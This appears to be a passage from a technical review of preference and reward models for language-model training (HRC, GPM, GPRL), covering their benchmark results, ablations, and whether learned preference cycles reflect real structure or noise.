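If the cyclic score is at most 1, an answer whose reward is 2 points higher than the others' beats them all, even if the others form cycles. The split between reward and cyclic score resembles HodgeRank's, except that HRC learns to predict both parts for new answers.

For the second term to be purely cyclic, the answers' vectors must average to zero. To see why, let m be the average vector. The GPM score then splits exactly into

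s(x,y) = [s(x,m) − s(y,m)] + s(x − m, y − m)

The bracket is a difference between two scores, so it gives a ranking. In one trained model, Huang and colleagues found that m was about (0.13, −0.51), a vector of length 0.53. Before the prompt's weighting, an answer's score against the average could therefore be as high as 0.53, while the maximum between any two answers is 1. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the supposedly cyclic part may contain some ranking information. Subtracting m from every vector and moving the bracket into the reward would separate the ranking from the cyclic part more cleanly.

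On RewardBench 2, HRC averaged 57.6 percent with Gemma 2B, compared with 55.9 for Bradley-Terry and 56.4 for the better GPM. With Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 71.0, 70.1 and 70.1 percent. These leads are small, and in three of 12 ablations, removing a component of HRC raised the average, by up to 0.6 points. Huang and colleagues also emphasise HRC's results on questions with several equally good answers. Its lead there over the better GPM appears to be one question with each base model, because all the scores are multiples of 1/102, which suggests that there were 102 questions.

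HRC did better as a training signal. Huang and colleagues used it to train a Llama model for three rounds, weighting the reward difference by 1 + λ/√t and the cyclic score by 1 − λ/√t in round t. With a Gemma-based preference model and λ = 1, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 33.1 percent before training to 44.8 percent. It reached 43.0 percent with equal weights, 40.3 percent with GPM and 40.1 percent with Bradley-Terry.

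The schedule lets us see which part of the model helps. The table shows the results of varying λ with a Llama-based preference model.

| λ | Weights in round 1 (reward, cyclic) | Weights in round 3 (reward, cyclic) | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1, 3 | −0.15, 2.15 | 37.3% |
| −1 | 0, 2 | 0.42, 1.58 | 38.7% |
| 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 40.6% |
| 1 | 2, 0 | 1.58, 0.42 | 41.9% |
| 2 | 3, −1 | 2.15, −0.15 | 40.2% |

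The best of these settings ignores the cyclic part in the first round and gives it about a quarter of the reward's weight in the last round. With the Gemma-based preference model, HRC led Bradley-Terry by 40.3 to 37.4 percent after the first round, when its training signal was just a scalar reward with doubled weight. That lead can't come from using the cyclic part as a training signal, though learning it alongside the reward may have improved the reward.

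In the row for λ = −2, the reward has a negative weight in every round, yet the model still improved by 4 points over its starting score. This is hard to explain unless the "cyclic" part contains a good deal of ordinary information about quality, as the non-zero average vector also suggests.

### GPM in reinforcement learning

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (GPRL) uses GPM as the reward for GRPO-style training. The method is meant to stop the policy from exploiting one aspect of the reward, such as length, at the expense of the rest.

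1. Sample eight answers to a prompt and have a frozen GPM turn each into a vector with three blocks.
2. In each block, average each answer's scores against the other seven.
3. Rescale these averages within the block, so that they have mean zero and standard deviation one.
4. Add the three results, using GPM's weights for that prompt, and use the total as the answer's advantage.

A controller also tracks each block's share of the variance between answers. If the shares drift too far from their starting values, the controller reduces the weight of blocks whose share has grown and keeps the policy closer to the original model.

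The paper started from Llama 3 8B and compared GPRL with GRPO using a Bradley-Terry reward model. Both reward models had 8 billion parameters.

| Test | GRPO with Bradley-Terry | GPRL |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| AlpacaEval, raw | 40.5% | 48.3% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.69 | 8.33 |
| WildBench (out of 100) | 35.4 | 38.0 |

GPRL's answers were also shorter, averaging 1,600 tokens instead of 1,893. SimPO, the best method without a reward model, reached a length-controlled win rate of 44.7 percent. GPRL's gains are large, but the main comparison uses only one starting model and one preference dataset.

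The paper attributes most of the improvement to the number of blocks. The length-controlled win rate was 44.2 percent with one block, 51.9 with two and 56.5 with three, then fell slightly with more. Giving all blocks a common scale instead of rescaling each one lowered the win rate by about 4 points, as did removing the controller.

These results don't show how much allowing cycles helps by itself. One block can already represent a three-way cycle, although the paper treats the one-block version as equivalent to a scalar reward, so the gain from using three blocks instead of one must come at least partly from something other than allowing cycles. Averaging within the group also removes much of the circular information. In the three-way cycle above, x scores 0.87 against y and −0.87 against z, so its average is zero, as are the averages for y and z.

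Cycles can still matter when the policy favours one answer. Suppose a group contains four copies of x, two of y and two of z. Each copy of z averages 0.25, because it beats the four copies of x and loses only to the two of y. Each copy of x averages zero, and each copy of y averages −0.25. Training shifts the policy towards z, after which y becomes the better reply, then x, and the cycle repeats. The policy may keep circling the equilibrium without settling there. For their related training method, Zhang and colleagues prove only that the average of the policies from all rounds approaches the equilibrium, but their experiments report the policy from each round.

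The paper could have tested whether cycles contribute to GPRL's gains by training three ordinary scalar rewards and combining them with the same rescaling and controller. That version would keep the multiple dimensions but exclude cycles within each. If it did as well as GPRL, the benefit would come from measuring several aspects of quality separately.

### Are the learned cycles real?

A model that can represent cycles can also fit cycles that are only noise. When the answers are equally good and each pair gets one vote, a quarter of triples are circular by chance. GPM can fit all three votes in such a triple, while a scalar reward can fit at most two, so GPM is more accurate on the training data, but both are right only half the time on new votes.

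If the answers differ in quality, fitting the noise makes a model worse at predicting new votes. Suppose three answers have Bradley-Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the votes happen to put the worst answer above the best, which completes a cycle. A model that reproduces this cycle will agree with 12 percent of new votes on that pair, while one that keeps the correct ranking will agree with 88 percent.

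Good evidence for real cycles would therefore come from predicting votes the model has not seen. A tester could take triples from ordinary preference data, train on two pairs from each, and predict the third. If the cycles are real, the cyclic model should beat a ranking model with similar capacity, especially where the two disagree. Chawla and colleagues ran a similar test, described earlier, by predicting hidden pairs in choices made by language models. The GPM and HRC papers test cycles only on data built to contain them, and the GPRL paper doesn't test them separately.

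A more direct check is to pick triples for which the trained model predicts a cycle and collect new human votes on all three pairs. The cycle is real for that population only if all three majorities match the predictions. If each true majority is two-thirds, 80 independent votes per pair would detect a given majority about 90 percent of the time and all three about three-quarters of the time.
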